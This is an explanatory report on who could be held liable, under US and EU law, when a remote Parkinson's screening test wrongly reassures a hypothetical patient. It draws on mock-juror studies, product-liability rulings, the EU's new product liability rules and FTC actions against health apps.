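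The closest legal cases and experiments involve chatbots, skin-cancer apps and hospital doctors, not Parkinson's tests. Any answer about liability in Anna's case is therefore a prediction, and it depends on how she came to take the test.

| Who might be liable | Likely claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company that made the test | Defective product or negligence | Every screening test misses some cases |
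| A clinic that sent her the link | Malpractice | The clinic may have told her to see a doctor about symptoms |
| A GP who relied on the result | Malpractice | Another careful GP might also have waited |

All three could also argue that the delay did her little lasting harm. If a court agreed, nobody would pay her much.

### Malpractice claims against a clinic or doctor

To win a malpractice case, a patient must prove four things: the clinician owed them a duty of care, the care fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague, this failure caused an injury, and the injury led to losses that a court can compensate. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), the framework is similar in the US and Germany, but American juries choose between experts hired by the two sides, whereas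 German judges usually rely on an independent, court-appointed expert.

If Anna found the test online on her own, she has no malpractice claim, because no clinician was responsible for her care. A clinic that sent her the link as part of her care would owe her a duty. Her lawyer could argue that a careful clinic would have asked about symptoms first and examined anyone with a tremor, whatever their test score.

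A GP would be most at risk of being found liable if Anna had mentioned the tremor at an appointment and the GP had sent her home because of a low score. PARK's score is weak evidence about a rest tremor, which a GP can check for in minutes. If the GP had instead examined her, found no slowness or rigidity, recorded this and asked her to return in three months, Anna would have trouble proving that the care was substandard, because even specialists often cannot recognise PD so early.

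Doctors might one day be at fault for not asking about such tests. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue that US courts could come to expect doctors to ask whether patients have used an AI chatbot, though this duty is not established law. They focus on medication advice but also include patients' conclusions about a diagnosis, such as Anna's belief that she did not have PD. They cite a survey of nearly 1,700 US doctors in which 29% had never had a patient mention using AI, although 30% believed that most patients used it.

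### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following AI advice, because courts tend to favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American laypeople and extended it to 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German doctors.

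Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on the dose of chemotherapy. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings. The 6.07 appears in the paper as 60.07, an obvious misprint.

| AI advice and the doctor's decision | US laypeople | German laypeople | German doctors |
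|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups judged doctors more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the advice was non-standard, the doctor's decision made no significant difference. The researchers describe the ratings for accepting and rejecting non-standard advice as equivalent, but this overstates the evidence from the German doctors, whose ratings are compatible with a gap of up to 0.67 points in favour of acceptance. That is almost as large as the 0.72-point gap for standard advice.

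Standard care for an unexplained tremor is an examination. A GP who skips it because of a low score is therefore closer to following the experiment's non-standard advice, and the score would probably give the GP little protection from liability. The experiment is only a rough guide, because it concerned treatment rather than diagnosis, and the participants did not hear witnesses or discuss the case as a jury would.

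Ignoring a correct warning from software looks riskier. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed.

| What the mock jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
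| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned its false omission rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of negative results that are wrong. Jurors who learned this rate were more sympathetic to the radiologist, but the effect might depend on how high the rate is. If 20% of the people tested had PD, PARK's false omission rate would be about one in 20. That could convince a jury that Anna's GP should not have relied on PARK.

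A follow-up study using the same invented case, described by Penn State, suggests that jurors also care about how a doctor uses the software. When the radiologist read the scan once, nearly 75% of mock jurors found a failure in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice and made the same mistake. A GP could apply this by examining Anna and recording the findings before looking at her score.

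### Is software a product under US law?

If Anna found the test herself, her main claim would be against the company that made it. Under strict product liability, she would have to prove that the test was defective but not that the company had been careless. US courts developed this rule for physical goods and have applied it less consistently to software.

A recent ruling helps a patient who claims that a remote test was defectively designed. As Etkin and Joralemon explain, a federal court in Florida held in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that an AI chatbot can be a product for claims about defective design. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the parties settled in January 2026 before an appeals court could review it, so other courts do not have to follow it. A PD test may fit the idea of a product better than a chatbot, because it does one job and processes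 every recording the same way.

Anna would still have to show what was wrong with the design, which in many states means pointing to a safer and practical alternative. A lower cut-off would have caught more cases, but the company could reply that it would also have caused many more false alarms. Anna's better argument is that the company could have asked about symptoms and told anyone with a tremor to see a doctor. That would have cost very little and not changed anyone's score.

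She could also claim that the company failed to warn her how often the test misses PD. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, makers of drugs and devices can often defend themselves against such claims by showing that they warned the doctor instead of the patient. Etkin and Joralemon argue that this defence does not apply when AI advises patients directly. The doctrine might still protect the company if a GP had used the test on Anna, although a GP cannot easily explain how the software reached its score.

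### What FDA authorisation does to state claims

Claims like Anna's usually arise under state law, but federal law can block some of them, which is called pre-emption. For medical devices, pre-emption depends mainly on how the FDA authorised the product. The US Supreme Court set out the main rules in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) and *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008).

| Status of the test | Effect on claims against its maker |
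|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Blocks most claims that would require more than the FDA did, but not claims based on breaking the FDA's own requirements |
| 510(k) clearance | Usually leaves claims open, because the FDA mainly checks that the device is similar to an older one |
| De Novo classification | Less settled, because the FDA sets special controls for that type of device |
| No authorisation | Gives no protection, and Anna's lawyer could use the lack of authorisation as evidence of negligence |

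The test with the most thorough FDA review could therefore leave Anna with the fewest claims against its maker. Pre-emption would not normally protect a GP from a malpractice claim.

### Proving that the delay caused harm

Anna must first prove that she would probably have received a diagnosis sooner without the low-risk result. Many people with early PD wait a year or more before they see a doctor, even without a reassuring test. A message telling her sister that she had cancelled an appointment because of the result would be strong evidence.

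Suppose there was a 70% chance that she would otherwise have seen a doctor promptly, and a 70% chance that the doctor would then have recognised PD. Each step is likely, but the chance of both is 49%, just short of the "more likely than not" standard in US civil cases. Juries do not normally multiply probabilities like this, but the company's lawyer could make the same argument without numbers.

Anna must then prove that an earlier diagnosis would have helped. No treatment has been shown to slow PD, so she could not easily blame the company for the progress of the disease. She could claim for symptoms that levodopa would have relieved, but at first she had only a slight tremor, which might not have needed treatment.

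Lost earnings could be worth more. If Anna gave up her job as a dental technician after 18 months because her hand had become too slow, and levodopa would have kept her at work, she could claim for six months' pay. Without such a loss, the cost of expert witnesses could exceed the value of her claim, and she might not find a lawyer to take it.

Some US states let patients claim compensation for losing a chance of a better outcome. If a delay reduced a cancer patient's chance of survival from 40% to 25%, for instance, the patient could claim for the lost 15 percentage points. The rule does little for Anna without a drug that slows PD.

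If a drug slowed progression by 30%, patients would worsen as much in two years of treatment as they would in 1.4 years without it. A two-year delay in treatment would then add about seven months' worth of untreated progression to Anna's disease, and the same wrong result could lead to a much larger claim.

### The EU's new product liability rules

If Anna lived in the EU, she could have a stronger claim against the company. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on her computer or on a remote server. The developer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if the developer was not careless. If the developer is outside the EU, she can claim against the software's importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

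The Directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that this has been corrected. Older products remain under the 1985 rules unless the developer substantially modifies them. Retraining a model could count as a substantial modification if it creates new risks.

The rules apply to both free and paid products if the developer supplies them as part of a commercial activity. A company could not avoid liability by giving the test away, but a university that offers it purely for research might fall outside the rules.

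A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. For products meant to prevent harm, such as smoke alarms, courts must consider whether they failed to prevent it. Anna could argue that a screening test is similar. The company could reply that nobody can expect a test to find every case, especially if it published the miss rate. As in the US, her stronger argument would be that the test reassured people with symptoms when it should have sent them to a doctor.

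The Directive also makes it easier to prove some parts of a claim.

| What Anna must prove | How the Directive could help |
|---|---|
| The test was defective | The court presumes this if the company withholds relevant evidence, if the test breaks safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned |
| The defect caused the harm | The court presumes this if the test was defective and the harm is typical of that defect |
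| Either of these, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult | She only has to show that it is likely |
| She suffered harm | No presumption |

The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. Machine learning is one of the Directive's examples of complex technology, and Anna would not have to explain how the model works to show that proof was too difficult.

**Disclosure of evidence** could matter even more. If Anna showed that her claim was plausible, a court could order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results for people with a tremor or internal discussions about the cut-off. The court could also require the company to present the evidence in a form she could understand, while protecting trade secrets. Anna might learn that her score was 0.48, just below the cut-off, and that the company knew such scores were unreliable.

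**The kinds of damage covered** are death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so someone who developed an anxiety disorder after a false alarm might have a claim. Financial loss without an injury does not count, nor does a breach of privacy. Anna could claim lost earnings if they resulted from an injury. The software did not cause her PD, so a court would have to decide whether two years of symptoms that could have been treated count as an injury.

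The company could reduce its liability by showing that Anna was partly at fault, perhaps because she ignored clear advice to see a doctor, but not by showing that a GP had also missed the disease. She would have three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. The final deadline is normally ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

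Her rights could also depend on where in the EU she lives, because each country must put the Directive into national law. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith. Sweden's proposed law would start on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026), about three weeks after the EU deadline. Individuals generally cannot sue a private company directly under a directive, so a late national law could leave some people with weaker claims.

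### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A claim that a clinic or GP used the test carelessly still falls under national law, not the new product rules, and Anna would usually have to prove fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission announced the likely withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive in February 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The withdrawal became official in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

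Some politicians want to revive it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law. Centre-right members argued that the AI Act was enough, but the Act does not give Anna a claim for compensation.

### How much does a disclaimer protect the company?

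The disclaimer "screening, not diagnosis" would be a weak defence against Anna's claim. She already thought of the test as screening that had found nothing, and the disclaimer did not tell her that screening can miss the disease.

A warning that included the miss rate and an instruction for anyone with a tremor to see a doctor would protect the company better. It would weaken Anna's claim that nobody had warned her and make it harder for her to blame her delay on the result. But if the main message on the screen was "low risk", she could argue that the design encouraged people to ignore the warning.

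The company might also try to exclude liability in its terms of service. In the US, the effect would depend on the state, the wording and the type of claim. In *Garcia*, the terms of service did not stop the court from treating the chatbot as a product. Under the EU Directive, a contract cannot exclude or limit the company's liability to an injured person, and warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe.

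### Action against unsupported health claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading advertising without proving that anyone was injured. In 2015, it challenged the makers of MelApp and Mole Detective, two apps that rated photographs of moles as low, medium or high risk for melanoma. The FTC alleged that the companies lacked adequate evidence for their claims.

MelApp's maker and the original developer of Mole Detective settled with the FTC and agreed not to claim that an app could detect melanoma unless human clinical testing supported the claim. MelApp's maker paid only $17,963, and Mole Detective's developer only $3,930. Mole Detective's later marketer also settled. The FTC had found no scientific evidence that the app could assess melanoma risk accurately.

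A later case involved Calmara, an AI app that checked photographs of a man's genitals for signs of sexually transmitted infections. It gave a verdict of "Clear!" or "Hold!!!" with a disclaimer that the man might still have an infection, according to The 19th (2024). Its maker, HeHealth, advertised an accuracy of up to 94.4% for more than ten conditions.

The FTC (2024) raised several concerns in a letter to HeHealth. Some of the people whose images the company used had never had a diagnostic test, the study had tested the model on few images, and four of the study's five authors worked for the company or were its paid consultants. The model had also been trained to recognise only four infections and was likely to be less accurate for people without visible symptoms. HeHealth agreed to withdraw the app, refund some customers and delete their data. The FTC closed the case without deciding whether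 the company had broken the law.

A company selling PARK could face similar questions about self-reported diagnoses and small test groups, although PARK's external tests give it better evidence than Calmara had. That evidence could support a carefully worded claim that PARK can distinguish people with diagnosed PD from people with no known movement disorder, but it would not support advertising that PARK "detects Parkinson's early".

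The FTC still acts against false health and AI claims. Retail Consumer Products Law (2026) reports refunds for people who bought treatment plans from Golden Sunrise Nutraceutical, which falsely claimed its products could treat PD and other diseases. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring three companies to pay a total of $930,000 over claims about an AI marketing service. Such cases can stop misleading advertising and sometimes return customers' money, but a refund for the test would not compensate Anna for two years without treatment.
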